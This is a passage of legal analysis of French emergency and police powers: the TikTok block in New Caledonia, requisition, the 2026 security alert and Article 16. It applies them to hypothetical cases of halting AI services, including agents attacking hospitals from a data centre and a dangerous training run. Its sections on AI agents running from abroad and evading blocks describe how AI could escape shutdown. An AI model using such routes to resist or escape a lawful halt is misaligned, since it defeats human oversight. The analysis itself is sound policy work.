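The second case came from Toulon, where the vice-admiral governing the port had banned bars from serving prostitutes and restricted soliciting to one district. Two women, Dol and Laurent, challenged his orders. In February 1919 the Conseil d'État held that police powers extend further in war than in peace, and that the judge must consider the time and place, the people targeted and the nature of the danger. It upheld the orders because troops were constantly passing through Toulon, where the authorities feared disease and leaks of military information.

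A government that blocked a chatbot would be using police powers beyond their usual limits, much as the admiral did. It would need the more far-reaching reasoning of the Heyriès case only if a statute prevented the block.

Judges later applied the doctrine outside wartime administration and became stricter about it. Massot (2013) reports in *Le Conseil d'État face aux circonstances exceptionnelles* that the Conseil d'État accepted survival measures taken by improvised local authorities during the mass flight from the German advance in 1940. It also accepted an August 1944 order removing from active duty officers who had not joined the Free French, after checking closely that the circumstances were exceptional and the measure proportionate. Massot, a former section president at the Conseil, traces the underlying idea to a 1913 ruling that let the government call up striking railway workers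 for military service. He doubts that judges would accept such a measure as easily today.

### The block in New Caledonia

Riots broke out in New Caledonia on 13 May 2024, while deputies in Paris were debating a bill to change who could vote in the territory's local elections. Since a 1998 agreement, only people who had lived there before that year and their descendants could vote. Opponents of the bill feared that letting newer residents vote would reduce the share of voters who were Kanak, the indigenous people. Armed groups clashed, several people died on 14 and 15 May, prisoners in Nouméa mutinied, and barricades blocked many roads.

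On 14 May, Attal decided to block TikTok. The territory's post and telecommunications office began applying the block the next day, and the state of emergency took effect that evening, at 8 p.m. Paris time. *Conseil d'État, n. 494320 del 23 maggio 2024* (2024), by the research service of Italy's constitutional court, describes the block as unprecedented in Europe. Macron had already raised the idea after the 2023 riots, when he told a meeting of mayors that the authorities might need to regulate social networks or cut them off when things got out of control, The Local reported. The government later played the remark down.

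Attal didn't publish a written decision, and his office's explanation changed. On 16 May it told the news site Numerama that TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, was the target of foreign interference and that rioters were relaying the disinformation. La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance*, the association's application to annul the block, cites a report by Viginum, the state service that monitors foreign interference online. Viginum found operations linked to Azerbaijan on Facebook and X, but not on TikTok.

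In court the government argued instead that rioters were using TikTok to organise violence. It produced about twenty screenshots, most of which, according to La Quadrature du Net, only described events or criticised the police. The association also reports that the government's representatives said at the hearing that "the profile of the rioters matched the profile of the users".

The government revealed its legal basis only on 20 May, in its written defence. Sacha Houlié, who chaired the law committee of the Assemblée nationale and was monitoring the emergency, told his colleagues that the government had never sent them the legal act behind the block. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 76* (2024), he adds that neither the 1955 law nor any other law in force could have supported the block.

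The first applications to suspend the block reached the Conseil d'État on 17 May. The urgent applications judge rejected them on 23 May without ruling on whether the block was lawful. The applicants had argued that a restriction this serious was urgent in itself, but the judge wanted evidence of its immediate effects on them. He noted that the block affected a single network, that other networks, the press, television and radio remained available, and that the government had promised to lift the block once the unrest ended. The Conseil d'État also mentions the government's claim that the block had helped to reduce tensions, but La Quadrature du Net says nobody proved this. Houlié thought the judge had rejected the case "rather conveniently".

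The state of emergency expired on 27 May in Paris, when it was already 28 May in Nouméa. Attal lifted the block on 29 May. The state's High Commission in the territory presented the lifting as a result of the end of the emergency, in a statement quoted by IRIS Merlin, a media law database.

### What the Conseil d'État decided in April 2025

The Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net and three individuals had also asked the Conseil d'État to annul the block under the ordinary procedure, which took ten months. On 1 April 2025 the full litigation assembly, which hears the most important cases, annulled the decision. TikTok had long been available again by then, so the judgment matters mainly for future attempts by a government to block a service.

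The Conseil d'État first defined the doctrine of exceptional circumstances. Such circumstances may, for example, hinder the normal working of public authorities, immediately endanger people's health or their access to essential services, or harm public order, in each case with particular gravity. When they arise, an authority that cannot act under the rules in force may urgently take any measure that is indispensable at the time of the decision. The administrative judge fully reviews whether these conditions are met.

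This definition mentions essential services, so it fits Case A, where agents are disrupting hospitals and communications networks, better than either trigger in the 1955 law does. It is less clear that it covers Case C, the training run that experts only predict will be dangerous. In 1983 the Conseil d'État accepted that the threat of a volcanic eruption in Guadeloupe in 1976 had amounted to exceptional circumstances, even though scientists had disagreed about the danger and the major eruption never came. But the volcano was already emitting ash, and a training run might show no comparable outward sign.

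#### Why the 1955 law was not an obstacle

On this point, the opponents mainly argued that Parliament had already decided when the executive may interrupt an online service. Article 11, II of the 1955 law covers only services that incite or glorify terrorism, and nobody accused TikTok of that.

The Conseil d'État accepted that a declared state of emergency in principle gives the authorities the means they need. But it held that they can go beyond the 1955 law when exceptional circumstances require it and no measure in that law, in another emergency regime or in ordinary law would be enough. It also rejected the argument that only the interior minister could order the block on TikTok.

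The doctrine is therefore a last resort, and its scope narrows as Parliament creates new powers. A Prime Minister who relied on it today would also have to show that the security alert created in August 2026 contained no suitable measure.

#### The conditions for a full interruption

As a rule, the executive can't interrupt an online public service outside the cases provided for by statute. In exceptional circumstances it can, if the interruption is indispensable. The judges then added three conditions for cutting off a service completely:

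1. The interruption is provisional.
2. No technical measure that restricts rights less is immediately available.
3. The interruption lasts no longer than the authorities need to find such a measure and put it in place.

Attal's decision passed most of this test. The judges accepted that the riots were exceptional, that TikTok's algorithms had spread calls to violence very quickly, and that the service could worsen the situation. Since no other technical means was immediately available, Attal was entitled to order a temporary interruption.

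The judges found that the block disproportionately restricted freedom of expression and access to information because the Prime Minister had cut off the whole service for an indefinite period that depended only on how long the unrest lasted. He had also not made its continuation conditional on the absence of alternatives, such as disabling some of TikTok's functions. On the same facts, the judges would probably have upheld a decision with a short time limit and a duty to look for alternatives.

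The ruling is less clear about what happens if officials look for a milder measure and find none. Read literally, the third condition ends the block when the search ends. But the judges also criticised Attal for not making the block conditional on alternatives being impossible to use, which implies that a block could continue for as long as no alternative existed. The second reading is more workable, because the first would require the government to restore a dangerous service just after establishing that nothing milder would contain it. But the second could let a temporary block become permanent in practice. A court would probably be less willing to accept the block once the government had had time to ask Parliament for a statute.

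### Can case law authorise censorship?

The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on freedom of expression only if they are "prescribed by law". La Quadrature du Net accepted that long-standing case law can sometimes count as law for this purpose if it is clear and foreseeable. It argued that the doctrine of exceptional circumstances was neither, because its limits were vague, the Conseil d'État had rarely applied it, and no government had used it to restrict expression. In the association's view, the early assumption that the government was using the 1955 law suggested that nobody had foreseen the real legal basis.

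The Conseil d'État answered in one sentence that the doctrine came from well-established case law and was therefore a sufficiently foreseeable legal basis. heise online's *Without a law* objects that the judgment doesn't identify that case law. Marie Laur, in Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025), doubts that the European Court of Human Rights would call a doctrine well established when the authorities had seldom used it since the Second World War.

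La Quadrature du Net had the better argument about May 2024. A lawyer could have foreseen that the government would claim extra powers during a riot, but could hardly have foreseen that it would claim the power to cut off an online service, because Parliament had limited website blocking to terrorism even in a state of emergency. An AI operator would find it harder to argue now that this power was unforeseeable, because the 2025 judgment describes it and its conditions.

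La Quadrature du Net also objected to the block's scope. It cited a 2020 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights compared blocking an entire website to banning a newspaper or television station, and required such measures to strictly target illegal content. The association added that the block had silenced people calling for calm, and that TikTok said it had received no government request to remove content. The Ligue des droits de l'homme argued that TikTok was no more dangerous than other networks and that posts had become more radical since the block. In 2025 the Conseil d'État addressed the scope through its condition on milder measures, but it did not hold that the lack of a prior request to TikTok made the initial interruption unlawful.

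Laur's broader criticism concerns the separation of powers. Parliament had defined the executive's powers in a state of emergency, and the Conseil d'État let the executive give itself more. The only check left was the judge, who declined to act while the block was in force and annulled it long afterwards. She also places the case in a history of France testing emergency powers in its colonies. Her point about timing is hard to dispute, and it would apply equally to a two-week AI halt.

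By contrast, the law firm Simon Associés questions in its newsletter, *Lettre des Affaires Publiques* (2025), whether the doctrine is still useful for maintaining public order under the new conditions. The firm suggests that governments may want a wider state-of-emergency law instead. But the conditions mostly affect how long a block lasts and how officials word it. They still allow a Prime Minister to act within hours when necessary, which is when the doctrine is most useful.

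### Applying the conditions to an AI service

The government would first have to show that cutting off the AI service was indispensable. Officials could at least collect screenshots of TikTok's public posts, but chatbot conversations are private and the operator holds the records. The government might have statements from arrested users or data from their phones, but it would struggle to show how often the service had contributed to the harm. It would also have to explain why it was targeting one model if people could quickly get the same help from a competitor. The Ligue des droits de l'homme made a similar argument about other social networks without success, but AI users can switch more easily because they don't need their friends to move too.

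The search for milder measures would probably decide most cases. An operator can restrict an AI service in many more ways than TikTok could restrict a video feed:

| Measure | Harm it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing certain requests | Help with arson or attacks | Users can disguise what they are asking for |
| Disabling tools such as web access, email or running code | Actions on outside systems | Written advice remains available |
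| Limiting agents, for example by requiring human approval of each action | Automated attacks | An attacker will approve every action |
| Limiting use per account | Mass production of messages | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Suspending accounts | Misuse by a few identifiable people | They can return under another name |
| Age limits | Harm to minors | Adults keep full access |

Almost all of these measures depend on the operator. An internet provider can see that a customer is connecting to the service, but encryption prevents it from telling a request about arson from one about homework, so it can only let the traffic through or stop it. Whether a milder measure is "immediately available" therefore depends largely on whether the operator can be reached and agrees to help.

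A full block of the service is easier to justify when the operator ignores the government than when it cooperates and can disable its agents within ten minutes. The government shouldn't be able to gain that justification by failing to ask the operator for help. The judges mentioned working with the provider "where appropriate", so an official would be wise to contact the operator before the block or at the same time, and to keep a record of the reply.

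Age limits are the least promising of these measures in an emergency. They make sense for protecting minors, and French law already uses them that way. Simon Associés report that in April 2025 the Paris administrative court upheld a system under which Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator, can order blocks on pornographic sites that don't check users' ages. The court accepted blocks on foreign sites as long as they prevented access only for minors in France. That system rests on a statute of May 2024, so it needs no exceptional circumstances. If young rioters were using a chatbot to plan fires, an age limit would restrict many harmless users and leave adult rioters unaffected.

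The time limit could be short. An operator that already has a switch for each tool needs hours, while one that has to retrain a model to refuse certain requests may need weeks. The Prime Minister could order a three-day block, state what officials will ask the operator to do in that time, and provide that the block ends as soon as an adequate measure works. An extension would require a new decision based on what officials had learned.

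### Do rights other than expression weigh less?

The Conseil d'État based its strict conditions on the importance of online public services to democratic, economic and social life. It mentioned private and family life, freedom of trade and freedom of expression, but it annulled the block on the grounds of freedom of expression and access to information.

A public chatbot receives some of this protection. People use it to find information and to get help writing what they want to say, although they don't normally publish on it or follow other people. The government could argue that losing a chatbot is less serious than losing a social network, where users also lose contact with a community they have built up. The operator could reply that the constitutional freedom covers access to information and that millions of people now use chatbots to find it.

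Halting an agent that books freight, writes software or manages a company's accounts would mainly restrict freedom of enterprise. If the agent is not an online public service, the three conditions for a full interruption do not apply directly. The general test still does, so the measure must be indispensable and ordinary powers must be insufficient. The older cases suggest that judges accept limits on commercial freedom more readily. In 1919 they briefly dismissed the losses of bar owners in Toulon, and in 2020 they left the ski lifts closed.

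The government would therefore be in a stronger position if it targeted agents and left the chatbot available, because the measure would be milder for the public and would restrict the less protected activity. But a commercial customer might be a hospital that uses the model to sort emergency calls. Suspending that use could put patients' lives at risk, and a judge would give that risk more weight than most forms of expression. An order could exempt such customers if the operator can separate them from the rest.

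### What a block leaves running

In its application, the association La Quadrature du Net used measurements from RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, to show how the TikTok block worked. To open a website, a device first uses a domain-name server to translate the site's name into a numeric address. At 11:04 p.m. Paris time on 15 May, devices in New Caledonia could still find TikTok's real address. By 9:49 the next morning, the local provider was returning a dummy address instead. The Prime Minister's office had said the block would affect only phones, but the measurements showed that it also affected the website.

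Users can avoid this kind of block by switching to another company's domain-name server or using a virtual private network. Providers can make evasion harder by dropping all traffic to the service's IP addresses. But TikTok's addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud business, which serves many other companies. AI services often run on such clouds too, so blocking their addresses might also cut off an unrelated shop or clinic.

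Blocking a service was also easy in New Caledonia, which has 270,000 inhabitants and a public telecommunications office that could carry out much of the work. In mainland France, the order would have to reach several large internet providers, many small ones and probably the companies that run alternative domain-name servers. The government would also have to respect EU rules on online services, which apply differently in New Caledonia.

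Even a perfect block would leave the model running abroad, where French companies could still use it through software on foreign servers. A large customer might also reach the operator's cloud through a private link that bypasses the public internet, and providers would have to find and block that link separately.

Agents are a bigger gap because an agent, once given a task, can work from a foreign data centre without any further connection from the user. If it is attacking a French hospital, its traffic comes into France from whatever machines it controls, which may have no visible connection to the AI service. Blocking French users from the chatbot would not stop the attack.

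A block would not affect model weights that people have already downloaded. The government could slow their spread to new users by blocking the site that distributes them, but it would have to justify cutting off everything else the site hosts.

### Applying the doctrine to Case B

In Case B, a service hosted abroad is causing harm in France. The closest match to the TikTok case would be a chatbot that helps rioters choose targets and avoid the police during serious unrest. The Prime Minister could order the operator to disable the relevant functions for users in France and, if it refused or didn't answer, order internet providers to block the service for a few days. Such an order could well be lawful if the evidence showed more than occasional misuse. Some rioters would get around the block with virtual private networks, but an imperfect block can still be useful, and the judges did not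 require the TikTok block to be impossible to evade.

The legal case for the same order would be much weaker if agents were attacking French networks from abroad. The circumstances might be more serious than in New Caledonia, with hospitals or telephone networks out of service, but blocking public access would do little to stop the attacks, so it could hardly be indispensable. The government would do better to have French network operators filter the hostile traffic and to ask the authorities of the country hosting the machines to stop them.

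The definition of exceptional circumstances makes it hard to block a service that gives dangerous medical advice or defrauds its users, because harm that builds up over months leaves time to use ordinary procedures or pass a law. A sudden change could be different. If, for example, an update caused a popular chatbot to recommend lethal doses of a common medicine, people's health would be in immediate danger, and a block of a few hours while the operator restored the previous version would be easy to defend.

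The doctrine creates no criminal penalties, so compliance would depend partly on the companies' goodwill. French internet providers would probably obey a written order from the Prime Minister, but a foreign operator might prefer to go to court. La Quadrature du Net cites a report in the newsletter La Lettre that TikTok agreed with the government in 2024 not to challenge the block. An AI company with millions of customers in France would have more to lose than TikTok had in New Caledonia. It could also prove its daily losses, which might persuade the urgent applications judge where the associations' general arguments about freedom of expression did not.

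## Stopping computers in France: requisition, site and power controls, and the 2026 security alert

Blocking public access, as the government did with TikTok, leaves the computers running. If the computers are in France, officials can go to the building, call its owner and have someone cut the network cable, provided a legal provision allows it. The most useful provisions are in ordinary codes, which officials normally apply to strikes, factories and power shortages, and most of these provisions don't require a declared emergency. The security alert that Parliament created in August 2026 adds less than its name suggests, and it does require a declaration.

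### What the state can requisition

Nineteenth-century armies used requisition, the power to demand goods or services in return for payment, to obtain horses, carts and lodging. Parliament rewrote the Defence Code's requisition rules in *Loi no 2023-703 du 1er août 2023* (2023), the military programming law for 2024 to 2030.

Under the rewritten code, the Council of Ministers can authorise requisitions by decree when there is a current or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the population, the territory or the institutions. It can also do so when a threat could trigger France's defence commitments. The decree specifies where requisitions apply and can empower administrative or military authorities to issue the individual orders. In urgent cases, the Prime Minister can issue the decree without the Council if national defence interests justify it. When these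 conditions are met, the government doesn't need to declare a state of emergency and use article 10 of the 1955 law.

The state can requisition any person or company, and any goods or services needed to counter the threat. In Case A, where agents in a French data centre are disrupting hospitals, that could include the cloud provider's technicians, and spare servers for the hospitals. The requisition must be proportionate and end when it is no longer needed. The state compensates direct and certain material losses, but probably not the profits a developer hoped to make from a new model. Refusing a lawful requisition is a criminal offence.

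Prefects also have their own requisition power, which Parliament added to article L. 2215-1 of the general code of local authorities in 2003. A prefect can use it in urgent cases when an actual or foreseeable breach of public order, health or safety requires it and the prefect's other means are no longer enough. The prefect can requisition goods, services and the people needed to run them, and "prescribe any useful measure" until the breach ends. The prefect must give reasons and state what the person has to do and for how long. Refusal carries up to six months in prison and a fine of 10,000 euros. The prefect can also have the measures carried out directly, which matters more against a large AI operator than the fine does.

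The best-known cases come from the pension strikes of October 2010, when prefects requisitioned workers at fuel sites. An administrative court suspended one order at the Grandpuits refinery because it covered nearly the whole workforce and so cancelled the right to strike. A few days later, the Conseil d'État upheld a narrower order at the Gargenville depot, which supplied Paris's main airport with jet fuel. A prefect who requisitions an AI operator's engineers should therefore name only the few who can do the job.

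Requisitioning computing capacity could be expensive, because when a prefect requisitions something that a company normally sells, the state pays the normal commercial price. If 10,000 AI chips rented for two euros an hour each, using them would cost 480,000 euros a day, or 14.4 million over a 30-day month. A government could afford that during an attack on hospitals, but it would have to justify the expense if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

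The state may also be able to obtain the same machines through a contract. A 2023 provision of the Defence Code lets it require a company with a defence or security contract to perform that contract before its other commitments. If a cloud provider had contracted to supply the armed forces with computing, the state could claim only the capacity covered by the contract, but a commercial training run might have to wait as a result.

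### Can a requisition make an operator stop?

A company that switches off its model supplies nothing, so a shutdown order doesn't look like a requisition. The payment rules also suggest that it isn't one. The state pays for a requisition because one person bears a burden for everyone else's benefit, whereas the owner of a dangerous activity normally bears the cost of stopping it. If the government classified a shutdown as a requisition, it might owe money to the company whose agents had disabled the hospitals.

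A government lawyer could answer that shutting down a large system is itself a service. Someone has to find the right programs, isolate the machines and keep other customers' data safe. Cloud providers' technicians do this work every day, and a prefect could requisition them to do it.

An order to a technician obliges the technician to work, but the state still needs authority to interfere with the AI operator's programs. The same is true when the police requisition a locksmith, who can lawfully open the door because the police already have the right to enter.

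Requisitioning the machines would fill that gap, because the state would then control their use and could decide not to run the model. The operator would object that the state wanted only to turn the servers off, not to use them. The state could reply that the test in the Defence Code is whether the goods are necessary to counter the threat, and that taking control of the machines behind an attack does counter it. This reply is fairly strong in Case A, especially if the state also needs the servers to work out what the agents have done, but weaker where the machines contain nothing the state needs.

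The prefect's power to prescribe "any useful measure" may avoid the difficulty, because read literally it allows an order to disconnect a server as well as one to supply a technician. The operator could reply that the phrase only supports the requisition power, since the same paragraph requires the order to describe the services demanded. No court appears to have settled the point for computers. The literal reading is the better one during an attack, because Parliament listed useful measures separately from goods, services and people, and allowed them only until the breach ends. A judge would probably be more cautious if the prefect relied on such a brief phrase to suspend a whole industry.

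### Police, environmental and electricity powers

Mayors and prefects can use general police powers to act on a single building. A mayor who faces a grave or imminent danger can order the safety measures that circumstances require, and a prefect can act when the problem extends beyond one municipality. An order to isolate computers attacking a hospital would resemble an order to clear an unsafe building, although the harm would occur at the hospital rather than where the computers are.

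The main objection is that Parliament has given some subjects to specialised authorities. In 2011 the Conseil d'État held that the mayor of Saint-Denis couldn't use general police powers to regulate mobile phone masts, because the state had its own system for electronic communications. An order from a prefect is legally safer than one from a mayor, and safer still if it concerns machines causing an immediate danger and doesn't try to set rules for AI in the department.

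Environmental law expressly allows the prefect to suspend a site's operations. Large data centres are usually "classified" sites because of equipment such as generators, fuel tanks and batteries, so they need a declaration, registration or authorisation. If the operator breaches the conditions attached to the site, the prefect can order it to comply by a deadline and, if it fails, suspend operations. That procedure is too slow to respond to an attack, and it depends on a breach that may have nothing to do with AI.

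The minister responsible for classified sites can also suspend one that presents dangers unknown when it opened, until those dangers are removed. In an urgent case, the minister doesn't have to consult anyone first. The Environmental Code protects public health and public safety, among other interests, and nobody who approved a data centre in 2020 was thinking about autonomous agents. The government could therefore argue that this power lets it suspend a data centre over the dangers of agents running there.

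It is a poor one, however. The regime deals with dangers that an industrial installation creates through fire, explosion, noise or pollution, and a server gives off the same heat whether or not its program is harmful. If this power covered the program, the environment minister could also suspend a printing works over what it printed. The suspension might also reach only the classified equipment, such as generators, in which case the site could keep its servers running on mains power.

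Electricity law has a similar limit. In a severe shortage, the network operators cut off customers in turn under a plan that protects hospitals and other priority users. The plan for the winter of 2022-2023, which the operators never had to use, provided for cuts of about two hours, but a data centre's generators can run for much longer. The energy minister can also take temporary safeguard measures in a serious energy crisis, when the network is under threat or when people's safety is at risk. A court would probably require the risk to people's safety to come from the electricity system, because the provision belongs to the rules on electricity supply, although its wording alone would cover failing hospitals.

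This could change if an AI attack were destabilising the electricity network. The minister would then be protecting the network, and disconnecting the site responsible would be an obvious safeguard. Technicians would still have to shut down the site's generators and batteries, or cut its data links at the same time as the power.

### Powers over networks and attacking computers

Anssi, the national cybersecurity agency, can act against domain names when their use threatens national defence or security. If someone registered the name for an attack, Anssi can have it blocked, suspended or redirected to a safe server. If an attacker is misusing an honest owner's name, the agency must first give the owner time to deal with the threat. These measures could cut AI agents off from a server that sends them instructions, but not from one they contact by numeric address, and the model would keep running.

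Anssi can also have monitoring equipment installed on the networks of telecoms operators, hosting companies and data centres when it learns of a threat to public authorities or important operators. It could use this equipment to trace an attack to particular machines. A prefect who knew which servers were involved could limit the order to them instead of covering the whole building, which would make the order much easier to defend.

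Article L. 2321-2 of the Defence Code allows state services to enter the computers from which a computer attack comes, to study the attack and neutralise its effects. This power applies to attacks on systems that affect the nation's military or economic potential, its security or its capacity to survive. The Prime Minister sets the conditions for these operations.

This article is the French law that best fits the machines in Case A. A serious attack on hospitals and communications networks should meet its definition, and ending the program responsible would neutralise the attack's effects. The article wouldn't justify shutting down a whole data centre if most of its customers had nothing to do with the attack. It also lets the state act itself, but not order an AI operator to act, so state technicians would have to get into the machines and find every copy of the agents, possibly without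 the operator's help.

The Prime Minister can also give orders to the potential victims. Article L. 1332-6-4 of the Defence Code, in the version that predates the pending cybersecurity bill, allows the Prime Minister to impose measures on operators of vital importance during a major crisis affecting computer systems. The state designates these operators because the country depends on their work, and they can include hospitals, telecoms companies and electricity suppliers. A Prime Minister could tell them to disconnect from an AI service within hours. The same power would apply to the AI operator if the state had designated it too, but the list is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has.

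### Why Parliament created the security alert

The security alert came out of planning for a possible war. The 2025 strategic review said that by 2030 French forces could be fighting a major war near Europe while France faced sabotage and cyberattacks at home. The government wanted to be able to move troops, build facilities and protect networks quickly in that situation, before the country was formally at war.

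The Conseil d'État's opinion of 26 March on the draft, *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), explains why the existing regimes weren't enough. General mobilisation and the *mise en garde*, a preparatory stage below it, impose heavy constraints because Parliament designed them for something close to war. The state of emergency focuses on public order, so it doesn't help the government respond quickly to a military threat. The opinion doesn't mention a lack of legal power to stop private computers.

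The Conseil d'État found the bill's conditions for declaring an alert precise enough, but its rules for ending one inadequate. It also recommended that special measures end when the alert does, and that authorities be allowed to skip compulsory consultations only for acts needed to respond to the threat. Both safeguards are in the final law.

The security alert was one article in a military budget bill, which the government presented in April and put through an accelerated procedure. The compromise text between deputies and senators, the Commission mixte paritaire's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026), is dated 23 June, and the Assemblée gave final approval on 1 July. Großwald's *France's Updated LPM Is Law* describes a dispute between the chambers over money, in which the Sénat wanted 14 billion euros more than the government had offered and settled for having 1.2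 billion of the planned spending brought forward to 2028.

According to Großwald, the Conseil constitutionnel cleared the law on 6 August, in decision 2026-907 DC. The Journal officiel marks where the Conseil has struck out part of a law, and there is no such mark in article 35, which creates the alert. An AI operator affected by a measure could still contest the article's constitutionality in court, unless the Conseil had expressly declared it constitutional in both its reasoning and its ruling and circumstances had not changed since.

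### What an alert allows

*Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) allows the Council of Ministers to declare an alert by decree for all or part of the country. The trigger most relevant to AI is a grave and current threat to national security, because the text expressly includes the continuity of essential activities and the protection of the population.

The government must tell both chambers of Parliament at once. A statute extending the alert must set a duration, though the Council of Ministers can end the alert sooner. The first period of two months is longer than the twelve days under the 1955 law, but the declaration also does less. The Conseil d'État noted that the declaration doesn't itself bring exceptional measures into effect, apart from simpler rules for some public contracts. The authorities have to justify each measure by the threat.

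| Defence Code article | What it allows | Use in an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| L. 2143-2 | Security perimeters around operators of vital importance | Controls who enters a site |
| L. 2143-2 | Permits for physical or remote access to designated operators' systems | May keep people or agents off a network |
| L. 2143-2 | Compulsory reporting of incidents | Helps the state detect and trace an attack |
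| L. 2143-3 | Faster public contracts, and orders to the health system | Hospitals could have to disconnect |
| L. 2143-4 and L. 2143-5 | Departures from regulations, and fewer consultations | Speeds up the use of an existing power |
| L. 2143-6 | Faster building work for the armed forces or displaced civilians | None |
| L. 2143-7 | Data on mobile network coverage | Shows where networks have failed |

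None of these articles lets the state order a company to switch off its computers. Most either exempt the authorities from rules that would slow them down or protect organisations the country needs. The state could designate a large AI operator for protection if losing its service would seriously disrupt the economy, and the perimeter and permits would then help keep its model running.

Incident reporting is the most immediately useful measure. Designated operators must tell the authorities without delay about any incident they know of that could interrupt their activity, or face a fine of 150,000 euros. If six hospitals and a telecoms company reported similar intrusions on the same morning, Anssi could recognise a single attack much sooner than if each handled its intrusion alone. But a developer whose model was attacking others would not have to report it unless the incident could also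 interrupt the developer's own activity.

During an alert, the government can allow named authorities to set aside national or local regulations in six fields, including electronic communications, transport and the security of vital activities. The departure must be strictly necessary and must not do disproportionate damage to the aims of the rule. An authority can use this power only for acts it already takes as part of its defence responsibilities. For example, if a decree required ten days' notice before an official could order changes to a telecoms network, the official could skip the notice but would still need an existing power to order the changes.

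This power covers only national and local regulations, so statutes and EU law are also outside it. An official couldn't use it to widen article 11 of the 1955 law, which allows online services to be interrupted only if they incite or glorify terrorism. The export field wouldn't stop a model's weights from leaving France in Case C either, because an EU regulation governs exports of sensitive technology.

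The government doesn't appear to have declared an alert since the law came into force. A declaration would have required a published decree and a notice to Parliament. During the riots of October 2026, public debate was about the state of emergency, and an alert would have added little to the government's powers against looting.

### Could access permits keep out AI agents?

The permit system comes closest to a rule about AI agents, because it covers remote access to any network or system a designated operator needs for its work. A hospital group, for example, might use agents to book appointments, manage supplies or update software. During an alert, the government could require permits for access to the group's network, and the agents would need some kind of authorisation to stay connected.

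The authorities grant permits after a background check under article L. 114-1 of the Internal Security Code to determine whether the behaviour of a person or company is compatible with the access requested. The 2026 law also requires them to notify "the person" under investigation. An AI agent has no police record and can't receive a notice, so the law was clearly written for other applicants.

Two possible readings of the rule are unconvincing. A strict official might conclude that no agent can obtain a permit and that designated networks must therefore remove all agents, which could disable routine programs the hospital depends on. The agents' supplier might argue that the rule covers only human access, not software, but then a person who had failed the check could send an agent instead.

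It makes sense to treat an agent's access as access by the person or company controlling it. The authorities could then check the supplier, and a permit could limit what its agents may do. For a general-purpose model, it would be unclear whether the check should cover the developer, the business that built the agent or the employee who gave it the task. The government should clarify this in the implementing decree that article L. 2143-2 requires.

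Even a clear rule would mainly affect agents that already have legitimate access, because an agent that breaks into a network would do so without a permit, and hacking is already a crime. Permits could still help where attackers had taken over a trusted maintenance tool, because hospitals would have to review every remote connection and close those without authorisation.

A more ambitious plan would be to designate the AI operator itself, require a permit for all remote access to its servers and then issue none. Chatbot users all reach those servers remotely, so the service would stop. This would be a misuse of power, since Parliament created the permits to protect an operator's activity, not to shut it down. A judge might also notice that the authorities never intended to run the background checks that permits for several million users would require.

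### Applying the powers to Cases A and C

In Case A, the government should start with ordinary powers. Once Anssi had traced the attack, the prefect could order the cloud provider to isolate the servers involved, and could requisition a few technicians to do the work. The order would rest mainly on article L. 2215-1, with general police powers in support. If the company refused, the prefect could have the measure carried out directly. State services could meanwhile enter the attacking machines under article L. 2321-2, and the Prime Minister could tell hospitals and telecoms companies which connections to close.

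A prefect's order covers only one department, so the operator's easiest way to avoid it would be to move the work to a city in another department. The government could have several prefects issue the same order, or adopt a national requisition decree under the Defence Code. It should also check which hospitals use other services on the same machines. The 2026 law will help, because it requires important employers to identify in their continuity plans the suppliers whose failure would endanger essential work.

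An alert would be lawful in Case A if the attack seriously threatened essential services. It would be worth declaring if the attack were widespread and likely to last, since incident reports and tighter access would help the victims, but it would have almost no effect on the data centre. The prefect's order also makes it harder to invoke the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, which is available only when existing powers are insufficient. The Prime Minister would have a stronger case for using the doctrine if a court read "any useful measure" narrowly, or if the agents were spreading faster than prefects could sign orders.

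In Case C, where experts predict that a training run will be dangerous, an alert based on that prediction alone would probably be unlawful. The 2023 law allows requisitions for a "current or foreseeable" threat, but the 2026 law allows an alert only for a "current" one. If "current" covered every credible forecast, the word "foreseeable" in the 2023 law would be redundant. The government could still argue that a nearly finished model is already a threat, even though the harm lies in the future.

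Requisition fits Case C better than any of the declared regimes. The government would still need evidence that the threat was foreseeable and not merely possible, such as test results from earlier checkpoints. It would also have to need what it requisitioned. It could requisition a copy of the unfinished model, the engineers who understand it and enough chips to test it, and assign the testing to INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. This would be a normal requisition, because the state would receive goods and services and pay for them.

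Testing the model might require a pause while engineers copied it, and could produce the evidence the government lacked. But the tests would use far fewer chips than the training run. If the state took all 10,000 chips for a test that needed 200, the operator could show that the real aim was to stop the run. The government could openly order a halt as a "useful measure", but it would have to convince a judge that a disputed forecast showed an urgent threat to public order. A judge is more likely to uphold a requisition limited to testing, although the training run could continue on the remaining 9,800 chips.

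## The President's exceptional powers under Article 16

If the President invoked Article 16 of the Constitution, the Constitution itself would be the legal basis for an order to stop computers, so the President would not need to find that power in the 1955 law or in any code. But the article applies only when the state has stopped working normally, and Charles de Gaulle is the only President to have used it, in 1961.

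### Two conditions, both required

Article 16, given in full in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution*, sets two conditions that must both be met. The first is a grave and immediate threat to the institutions of the Republic, the nation's independence, its territory or the fulfilment of its international commitments (the threat condition). The second is an interruption of the regular functioning of the "constitutional public authorities" (the interruption condition). These authorities are the bodies that govern the country under the Constitution, chiefly the President, the government and Parliament. They do not include hospitals, telecoms companies or prefectures.

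A serious attack by AI agents could meet the threat condition. The interruption condition is much harder to meet, because the constitutional authorities can keep working even in a grave crisis. The government declared a state of emergency on the night of the November 2015 attacks, and in March 2020 Parliament passed a new emergency law within a week.

### How the President invokes the article

The President must first officially consult the Prime Minister, the presidents of both chambers and the Conseil constitutionnel. The Conseil publishes a reasoned opinion on whether the conditions are met, but nobody the President consults has a veto. The President then signs the decision alone, without the Prime Minister's countersignature, and informs the nation in a message. Parliament meets automatically, and the President can't dissolve the Assemblée nationale while the powers are in force.

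The President must also consult the Conseil constitutionnel on each measure, but it doesn't publish those opinions. Chevallier (1962), in *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française*, regretted this secrecy because he thought no President could politically defy a published objection. He considered a nuclear attack that made consultation impossible, and concluded that the President would then have to act outside formal legality. An AI attack on communications is less likely to prevent consultation, since the people the President must consult normally work in Paris and can meet in person.

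### What the President may order

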